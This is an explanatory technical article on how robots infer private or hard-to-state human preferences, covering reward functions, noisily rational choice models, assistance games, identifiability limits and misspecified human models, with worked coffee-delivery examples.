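# Robots and Human Preferences That Are Private or Hard to Model

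## The hidden objective and how robots model it

Robots that hand over tools, feed patients, carry cups across kitchens or drive passengers act on someone's behalf, so they need some account of what that person wants. Engineers usually supply it as a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers meaning better. The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest total. The rules of chess more or less settle what the numbers should be, but a robot that serves a person has no such rulebook. The right numbers would describe what the person wants from the robot's behaviour. This is the person's true objective, and the robot cannot observe it directly. It instead optimises a modelled objective, often called a proxy in the literature, which is a function that a designer wrote or an algorithm estimated.

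*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward for robotic feeding into a task reward, which scores whether the food reached the mouth, and a preference reward, which scores how it got there. The robot starts with only the task reward. The simulated users penalise spilled food, contact in the wrong place and force above about ten newtons, and each user weights these penalties differently. A robot that pursues the task reward alone can deliver every spoonful while jabbing the person it feeds.

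### Three ways the objective stays out of reach

"The robot does not know what the person wants" covers three difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

A person may know their preference when the robot does not. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug down from a cabinet while someone sits nearby. The arm holds the mug higher above the table than that person would like, but its sensors can't measure the preference. The paper therefore treats the preference as a hidden part of the state of the world that only the person can observe. The preference differs between users and can change from task to task, or even from day to day. If the robot's only problem were that it can't observe the preference, it could ask the person.

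Often, though, the person has the preference but cannot state it in full. Someone may readily say that the cup should stay away from the laptop but be unable to say how long a detour that is worth. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that robots should optimise for what people want internally but "can't necessarily explicate", and cites King Midas as an example of the danger of taking a stated wish literally. Whether more time would let people state their preferences in full depends on what one assumes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suppose that a designer with enough time could write their preferences out as a computer program. They use "specification uncertainty" for the designer's uncertainty about what that program would be when there is almost no time to write it. On their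 account, the preference is definite but has not been written out. Dragan's wording also allows for preferences that people could not put into words however long they had, and for those the robot has to rely on what people do.

A robot observes only part of what people do, sometimes because it has to act before they finish. A driver's whole path through an intersection would reveal a lot about how aggressively they like to drive, but a car that has to coordinate with them sees only the first few seconds. Dragan handles this by adding up, for each possible objective, the probabilities of all the ways the person might continue.

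In other cases, the behaviour a robot can observe does not reveal the preference. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, its path gets longer and its posture changes. The person might have wanted any of these changes. Moving the arm also cannot express a preference about where a cup stands relative to the laptop, because both objects stay where they were. Ngui and colleagues tested a scene with a laptop to avoid and a harmless cup beside it. None of the learning methods they compared identified the laptop as the object that mattered from corrections to the robot's motion. When the correction moved the laptop and left the motion unchanged, one method learned something close to the right preference. The researchers produced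 the corrections themselves, so the test does not show how ordinary users would correct the robot.

### States, features and weights

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, it is the position and speed of each joint and the locations of the objects around it. An action is what the robot does next, such as the torque it applies at each joint. A trajectory is the sequence of states from start to finish. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a reward function can use, such as distance to the laptop or the tilt of the cup.

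The commonest reward function in this field is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of feature 1 in state s, and θ₁ is its preference weight, or how much the feature matters to the person. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's physical effort, so a good result that the person had to push the robot into scores worse than the same result without pushing. The n weights represent everything the model includes about what the person wants, and a robot that knew them could work out the best motion by ordinary planning.

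The weights can express only the preferences that the features allow. Suppose someone wants the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but does not care when the cup is closed. Separate weights on nearness to the laptop and on whether the cup is open cannot represent this preference, so the robot needs another feature that combines the two.

A robot bringing coffee to a desk is an example small enough to compute by hand. It can take a short route past a laptop or a route twice as long that avoids the laptop. The reward for each route is a weighted sum of its length and whether it passes the laptop. Length has weight −1 for everyone, and passing the laptop has weight −3 for a person who minds and 0 for a person who doesn't. If the short route has length 1, its reward is −4 for a person who minds and −1 for a person who doesn't, while the long route's reward is −2 for both. The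 robot's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider, contains only two objectives, one for each kind of person.

### How a choice becomes evidence

Now the person carries a cup along one of the two routes while the robot watches, and goes the long way round. If people never erred, one such trip would settle the matter, since only someone who minds has a reason to take it. But people misjudge distances and get distracted. The usual allowance for this is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann rationality: the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability that a person picks option c is

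P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked. The coefficient β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With β = 1 the coffee example comes out as follows.

| | Person minds | Person does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of short route | 4 | 1 |
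| Cost of long route | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of long route | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The robot maintains a probability distribution over the possible objectives, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each objective by the probability of the observed choice under that objective, then rescales the results to sum to one. From a prior of 0.5, one trip by the long route raises the probability that the person minds to 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or about 0.77. A second such trip raises it to about 0.91. The second update treats the two trips as independent, which overstates the evidence if the person is merely repeating a habit.

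If the person had taken the short route on the first trip, the belief would have dropped to 0.14, a bigger change than the rise to 0.77. Someone who minds but takes the short route loses 2, while someone who does not mind but takes the long route loses only 1, so the long route is the more likely mistake and therefore weaker evidence. If both routes share their first metre, watching the person cover that metre does not change the belief.

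The belief depends heavily on β. A single long trip moves it to 0.95 when β = 3 but doesn't change it when β = 0. Losey and colleagues observe that a robot that treats a push as a random disturbance in effect assumes people are equally likely to take any action, which is the β = 0 case. Conventional robot arms behave this way, yielding while the person pushes and returning to the old path once the person lets go.

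The exponential form can be derived in at least two ways. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for "good enough". Among all patterns of choice whose average reward falls short of the best by a given margin, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumption about the person. A wider margin means a lower β. An older derivation goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, and Pitis (2026) retraces it in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their value, regardless of the other options available. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So the function ψ that turns differences into odds must satisfy ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and if better options are always likelier, ψ must be exponential.

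Pitis offers these conditions as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose. They are less reliable as a description of people, and the requirement about other options fails when some options are nearly identical. Suppose the coffee example had two long routes a hand's breadth apart, each with cost 2. The formula would then raise the chance that a person who does not mind goes round the laptop from 0.27 to 0.42, and seeing one trip round would lift the robot's belief that the person minds to only 0.69. These numbers change only because the robot counts the options differently. When a person gives a demonstration or pushes the robot's arm, the robot isn't told which options the person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can spoil the inference.

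They accept the risk because the same method can then interpret almost anything a person does. For instance, a person who switches a robot off is treated as choosing the motion cut short at that point over the motion as planned. In practice, exact updating is infeasible because the weights can take any value and the options are all possible trajectories. Losey and colleagues therefore track only the most probable set of weights instead of the full belief.

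The designer also has to supply the prior, though most work interprets the 0.5 as the robot's own initial uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues object that such a prior is a component of the robot, and that it makes little sense to evaluate a robot against one of its own components. They instead evaluate the robot using a prior that represents the designer's uncertainty. The calculation is the same under either interpretation, but a robot that does well under its own prior may do badly under the designer's.

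### The assistance game

So far the person acts and the robot watches. An assistance game puts both to work in one model: person and robot share a single reward function, and only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, and their title adds that the person can cooperate in it. The game consists of:

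- a set of world states S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
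- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The human sees θ at the start but the robot never does, so the robot can base its choices only on what has happened so far. In the coffee example, Θ has two members, each with probability 0.5 under P₀, and the actions are the routes.

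The person and the robot share a reward, so both are rewarded when a person who wants coffee gets it. The robot does not want coffee for itself. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without adding a reward term for teaching or learning. It also changes what the robot can infer from an action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on assistance games, states that how the robot's belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done under every other goal. Someone who knows that the robot is watching might take the long route purely to signal their goal, in which case the figures 0.88 and 0.27 would be wrong.

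Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the history, though finding the best strategy can still be very hard.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the term hidden-goal MDP in 2010, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues set out the full theory in a 2014 journal article, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their version, the user starts each episode with one goal from a finite list,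 such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal. The user is modeled as a fixed rule for choosing actions, which need not be a good rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a special case of their game. In their game, the human is also a player and can therefore choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

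Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both origins and show that the definition does not require θ to be a short list of weights. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan. θ is the whole blueprint, and a block earns +1 if it matches and −1 if it does not. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

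### Stable, shared and expressible as a number

The game requires a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, and Fern and colleagues keep the goal fixed within each episode. If a robot has reached a belief of 0.91 that a person minds something, it can reuse that belief the next week only if the person's preference hasn't changed.

It also requires the person to know their own objective from the start, which they may not, even if the objective never changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best option by copying the viewer's latest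 pick. But the observer can't reliably learn how much better that option is than the others, because for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some such viewer for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. A robot in this position might learn to go round the laptop but never learn whether the penalty for passing it is 3 or 30. If the viewer is noisily rational and their own estimates converge on the truth, an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can work out each reward from how often the viewer picks each option.

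Requiring identical payoffs is also a strong condition. Dragan starts from a more general game in which the human and robot may have different rewards. Driving requires the more general game because a car shares its passenger's objective but competes with other drivers for gaps in traffic. When payoffs are identical, the person gains nothing by keeping the robot ignorant, so the model doesn't account for deliberate concealment. The definition also covers only one human, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing objectives as a possible extension.

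Finally, the objective has to be expressible as a reward function, which puts every pair of outcomes on one scale, and people sometimes decline to do that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a choice model in which a person may call two options incomparable when the difference in their utility is too small to discern. This is a mild departure, since the person still has a single underlying utility. A person might instead have no common scale for a quick coffee and a safe laptop, and take the short route one day and the long route the next. A robot that applies the noisily rational formula and considers every possible weight will conclude from an even split that the routes have equal reward and that the penalty for passing the laptop is exactly 1. More observation only makes it more certain. Making the long route slightly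 shorter would reveal the error, because an indifferent person would start to favour it, while a person who could not compare the two might go on choosing as before.

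## What a person's behaviour leaves undetermined

The robot in the coffee example considered only two objectives, and a few trips by the long route were enough to favour one of them. A robot that considers more objectives will find some that predict the same trips, and it cannot tell these apart however long it watches. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out. Researchers study identifiability by supposing that the robot already knows how often the person takes each action in every situation. If several reward functions still fit, more data of the same kind cannot narrow them down.

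### Different rewards, same choices

The simplest case is a change of scale. For the person who minds the laptop, doubling both preference weights changes the rewards of the short and long routes from −4 and −2 to −8 and −4. The noisily rational formula depends only on the products β · r, and halving β from 1 to 0.5 at the same time returns these to −4 and −2. The probability of the long route therefore stays at 0.88, and the probabilities in every other choice this person faces are also unchanged. Observing the person's choices can't reveal whether they have strong preferences and choose carelessly or have mild preferences and choose carefully.

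The scale of a person's reward rarely matters for a robot that serves only them, because doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a robot with the wrong β still ranks all courses of action correctly in the environment where it learned, as long as the rest of the noisily rational model holds. Scale matters when the robot has to weigh this person's reward against something else, such as a second person's reward or the disruption caused by asking a question.

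Choosing a unit removes the problem. If length has weight −1 by convention, the robot can recover both β and the laptop penalty from two detours of different lengths. The log odds of taking the detour are β × (penalty − 1) when it has length 2, and β × (penalty − 2) when it has length 3. For the person above, these are 2 and 1, so β is 1 and the penalty is 3.

Tasks with several steps allow a less obvious change, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward R with

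R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, where s₀ is the starting state. Every course of action from that state loses the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Suppose a cup is either in the kitchen or on the desk, γ is 0.9, and the person gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the cup on the desk. The kitchen has potential 0. The last two columns show the shaped rewards for two choices of the desk's potential.

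| Step | Original reward | Desk potential 10 | Desk potential 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stays in kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup moves to desk | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Cup stays on desk | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cup moves back to kitchen | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The original reward describes someone who likes having coffee on the desk. With potential 10, the person likes the coffee to arrive, hates to see it taken away and does not care about it in between. With potential 20, the cup slightly bothers them while it stands there. All three people would behave the same way, because in every column bringing the cup and leaving it there is worth 10 in total, and leaving it in the kitchen is worth 0.

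When an action's outcome depends on chance, a person's behaviour may not show how they value each outcome. Suppose that carrying a cup quickly spills it one time in ten. A reward of +1 for a clean trip and −9 for a spill averages 0, as does 0 for both, or −1 for a clean trip and +9 for a spill. A person who decides by averages is equally willing to hurry under all three, including the one in which they enjoy spills. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states s′ while keeping the average fixed.

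### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward function would leave each common kind of data unchanged. Their results assume that data is unlimited, that β is known wherever choices are noisy, and that people choose the way the robot assumes.

| Data | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only changes to the reward for impossible events |
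| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; changes to the reward for events that no run can reach |
| Error-free choices between stretches of any length | Positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |
| Noisily rational actions | Any potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Error-free actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

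Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate shows how close the decision was. A person who minds the laptop and never errs takes the long route every time, which fits any penalty above 1. A noisily rational person takes it 88% of the time, which fits only a penalty of 3. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the precise form of the noise. If people's mistakes do not follow the exponential formula, the robot will still compute a penalty from the 88%, but that penalty will be wrong.

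Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on how the robot uses the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider it harmless for a task if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. By this test, most of the data in the table is enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where the robot learned. Error-free comparisons can fall short, because a robot that knows only that a clean trip beats a slow one and a slow one beats a spill can't work out how much risk of a spill to accept for speed.

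Error-free actions reveal what is best but, except in trivial environments, leave the ranking of everything else open, as Skalse and Abate show. If someone blocks the best route, a robot that has only watched a flawless person may be unable to tell which of the others to take. Such a person also never visits many of the possible states, so the robot learns very little about the rewards there.

### When the environment changes

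A robot with a shakier grip now carries the cup and spills it half the time instead of one time in ten. The three reward functions that previously agreed now give hurrying average rewards of −4, 0 and +4. The person's behaviour didn't favour any of them, so the robot could just as well have learned that it should hurry.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if S′-redistribution leaves the data unchanged, then for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed and any average value, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that value. Skalse and Abate add that even if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one, two reward functions can fit the same behaviour and rank the robot's options in opposite orders.

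These results limit what anyone can guarantee, but a typical learned reward may do much better. They also assume that the reward can depend on the next state separately from the action. If it depends only on the current state and the action, S′-redistribution is no longer possible, although some shaping is. A reward that is a weighted sum of a few features leaves even less undetermined, which is why two detours were enough to determine the laptop penalty. That precision comes from the designer's choice of features, so the penalty may be wrong if the features are poorly chosen.

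Potential shaping, by contrast, preserves the best behaviour however the outcome probabilities change, provided that the discount factor stays the same. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the best behaviour under the column for desk potential 20, because the penalty of 1 for each step on the desk then adds up to about 99, far more than the 19 for delivery. A robot that learned this column and planned with the new factor would leave the coffee in the kitchen and carry back any cup it found on the desk.

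People may well discount differently from robots. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which behavioural research often finds fits people better than exponential discounting. In their example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they have the membership, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they don't exercise. Someone who did not foresee this would buy the membership and never use it, while someone who did would not buy it.

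A robot might watch such a person indefinitely and then plan for them with a constant discount factor. In nearly every environment, each reward function has another that would produce the same behaviour in the person but a different best plan for the robot, unless the robot's discount factor matches the person's discounting over the first step. The robot could therefore predict the person perfectly and still not know whether they would be better off exercising.

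### When the robot does not know how the person plans

So far, the robot has known how preferences turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, a rule that takes in a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The robot knows the behaviour completely and has to work out which pair produced it.

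Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because some planner always turns it into that behaviour. Take a person who always carries the cup round the laptop. They may want to protect the laptop and plan well. They may want the cup as close to the laptop as possible and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it. Or they may want nothing and go round out of habit. The second explanation is the earlier change of scale with −1 in place of 2. Reversing the sign of every weight and of β leaves β · r unchanged.

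Watching the person in more environments does not help, since a perverse planner can behave perversely in all of them. The resulting loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

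Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair, and most of the paper is about why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd pair. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the true pair and its negative are about equally complex.

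Those results hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for telling error from preference.

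The argument about negatives does not depend on the conjecture, but it still allows some difference in complexity between the two signs, because "about equally complex" means within a fixed number of bits. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a gap of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour one sign, but the argument gives no reason to think that sign is the right one.

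### Whether assumptions or other evidence can break the tie

People routinely judge what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Designers could give a robot the same assumptions, and how many it would need is worth checking.

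One weak assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the explanations that a person always defeats their own purposes or wants nothing. It does not rule out the explanation that they want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included, and a robot that accepted this would reproduce their spills. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few ordinary features rules out that explanation too. In the coffee example, these two assumptions are enough to establish that a person who keeps going around the laptop wants to avoid it.

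Ordinary features and the assumption that people usually get what they want are not enough to determine why a person keeps taking the short route past a laptop. The person may not mind passing it, or may mind but never notice it. Both explanations fit those assumptions. To choose between them, the robot needs a specific theory of attention, and if that theory is wrong, the robot will misread the person however long it watches.

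Other evidence might take the place of such a theory. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea on a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want his money and have gone by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. Finding that the procedure in Alice's head computes the odds from the cards would settle the matter only if the part labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, which is one more assumption. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer assumes that she is trying to get what she wants. Asking her has the same problem, because her answer is also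 behaviour that some planner produced.

Rankings of people are another source. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators of differing skill and discards any reward function that fails to separate the better ones from the worse. Many reward functions can remain, so the method picks one that places the demonstrators as far as possible above a baseline known to be bad. Such a ranking would rule out the negated reward, which places the worst demonstrator on top. Someone still has to judge who is better, and that judgement is a normative assumption supplied as data. It is easy to make, though, because people can often tell a good driver from a bad one without being able to write down what makes the difference.

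A robot can choose between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well, but to do so it must make an assumption that observation cannot check. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption needed to tell whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, but the assumption becomes much more contestable when the robot has to decide which of the person's habits are mistakes.

### Acting on every reward that fits

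Even with a good model of the person, the robot is usually left with a set of reward functions that fit. Most methods pick one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output x whose worst result over the whole set is least bad:

x = arg min over x′ of [ max over r in F of L(r, x′) ]

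Here F is the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, and L(r, x′) is the loss from choosing x′ if r is the true reward function. The same calculation gives the worst-case loss, so the designer can see whether the feedback was informative enough for the job.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one way of behaving to another. It finds the largest and smallest answers given by reward functions that fit the person's feedback, and returns the midpoint. In a small simulation, a person assigned values to three kinds of object along a road, and the task was to estimate how much they preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have given an error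 of 1.64. Halving the worst possible error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not show which direction the person preferred.

The coffee example also shows that a robot's choice can depend on an assumed maximum penalty that the person's behaviour doesn't reveal. Someone who never errs and always takes the long route must have a laptop penalty above 1. Now the furniture moves, the long route has length 5, and the robot has to commit to one route. If it allows for penalties up to 10, the short route could be as much as 6 worse than the long one, while the long route could be at most 3 worse than the short one, so the robot takes the long route. If it allows only for penalties up to 6, the short route could be at most 2 worse, so the robot goes past the laptop.

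In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this criticism of the worst-case rule themselves, and add that it can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They recommend planning with the average of the rewards that fit. An average also needs limits, and the obvious ones introduce a bias. Treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some behaviours more probable than others before the robot has seen anything. Lazzati and Metelli derive limits that remove this bias, but the robot still can't learn from those limits how much a particular person cares about a laptop. In the coffee example, a robot using a plain average over penalties from 1 up to the ceiling switches routes when the ceiling reaches 7, just as it does under the worst-case rule.

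Both rules also work only if the set excludes the negatives that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If every reward function in the set appears alongside its negative, the average is zero and every plan scores the same. If the set contains every possible reward function, the worst-case rule cannot guarantee a shortfall smaller than half the largest possible one.

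## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Planning with every reward function that fits the person's behaviour only helps if the true one is among them, and which ones fit depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose a chair that the robot cannot see blocks the short route to the desk. The person has to carry the cup the long way round, so the trip is no evidence about the laptop. A robot that knew about the chair would keep its belief that the person minds at 0.5. A robot that doesn't know applies the usual formula and raises that belief to 0.77. If the chair stays there, the error grows with each trip, and after five trips the belief is 0.997. The robot will then bring coffee by the long route to someone who does not mind the short one, even after the chair has gone.

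### Options the person did not have

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. The cheap packet next to it holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

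If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can at least detect the error and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues classify the errors that a robot can't detect this way. They sort them by whether the best option that either the person or the robot considers was really available to the person, and by whether the robot's list omits real options, adds imaginary ones or does both. They then simulated each class 24 times on grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about lava and about time. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with one that learned from the same demonstration with the correct list of options.

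| Class | The robot's list | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds imaginary options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because most errors were too small to change what the robot did. Imagining options that the person did not have does little harm if the person already had the best one, since they would have turned the others down anyway. In the coffee example, if the person does mind the laptop, the hidden chair moves the robot's estimate towards the truth. Imagining an option does harm when it is better than any the person had. For a person who does not mind the laptop, the short route is such an option, and the robot wrongly assumes that they chose not to take it.

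In the first two classes, the losses and gains cancel exactly on average, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

In the worst class, average regret was about nine times that of the next worst, and one run reached 24.7. In this class, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person prefers. In one example, the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot knew about that path but not the other, and wrongly assumed the person could also take several shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person liked long trips and lava. The chair has the same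 effect when the person doesn't mind the laptop, because their only real option is the worse of the two on the robot's list.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots a broad list of options, which makes the worst class of error less likely. This would not have helped with the chair, where the list was already too broad, or in their one test with a realistic bias. In that test, a simulated person assumed that a path had to end at the goal, while the robot also considered paths that never reached it. The best path avoided the lava and did not end at the goal, so the person demonstrated a long one that crossed lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67. The other tests used random lists, so the averages don't show how often real people would cause each kind of error.

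### Information the person had and the robot did not

A robot can guard against misreading a person's choices by allowing for obstacles it cannot see. If it starts with a one-in-five probability that something permanently blocks the short route, one trip by the long route raises its belief that the person minds to 0.69 instead of 0.77. Three trips raise it to 0.78, but the belief then falls, reaching 0.57 after twenty. On the noisily rational model, even someone who minds would have taken the short route once or twice by then, so never taking it suggests an obstacle. However, a person who takes the long route out of firm habit would be just as consistent, and the robot would mistake the habit for an obstacle.

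*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in medical records. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, inverse reinforcement learning will infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. An equally plausible explanation is that every decision was right and the record is incomplete.

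Their method finds the single reward function that best explains all the decisions. It then holds this function fixed and, for each episode, finds the smallest adjustment to the reward that would make the decisions look optimal. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information could be missing. In a navigation task where a hidden fact determined whether to turn left or right, the average adjustment was 1.2. With two independent hidden facts, it was 2.7. In intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, it was 13.7 when the method was given only the time, and 5.6 when it was given every recorded measurement.

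Benac and colleagues assume from the start that the doctors chose well, so a large adjustment does not prove that information is missing. The method also relies on people acting differently in situations that look the same in the record. If the chair blocks the short route only on some days, the person's route will vary and the method can flag that something is missing from the record. If the chair is always there, dislike of the laptop explains every trip without an adjustment.

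### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct objective. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it may not, but that it will under certain conditions. They measure the error in the model by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows when the model gives a low probability to things the person often does. They measure the error in the objective by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

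The negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of recorded actions. However small the allowed divergence from the model, some pattern of human behaviour stays within it and still misleads the robot. The error in the inferred objective is then more than half the largest squared distance between any two objectives in the hypothesis space, even though each recorded action is the one that person was most likely to take.

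A dial that turns from 0 to 1 illustrates the construction. Someone with θ near 1 likes high settings, and someone with θ near 0 likes low ones. In this example, the person's θ is about 0, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely to choose settings in a tiny interval around 1 than the robot's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model is nearly perfect. But the robot sees only one choice, which happens to be a rare setting of 1, and infers that θ is about 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data happens to be. A longer and more typical record would consist mostly of low settings.

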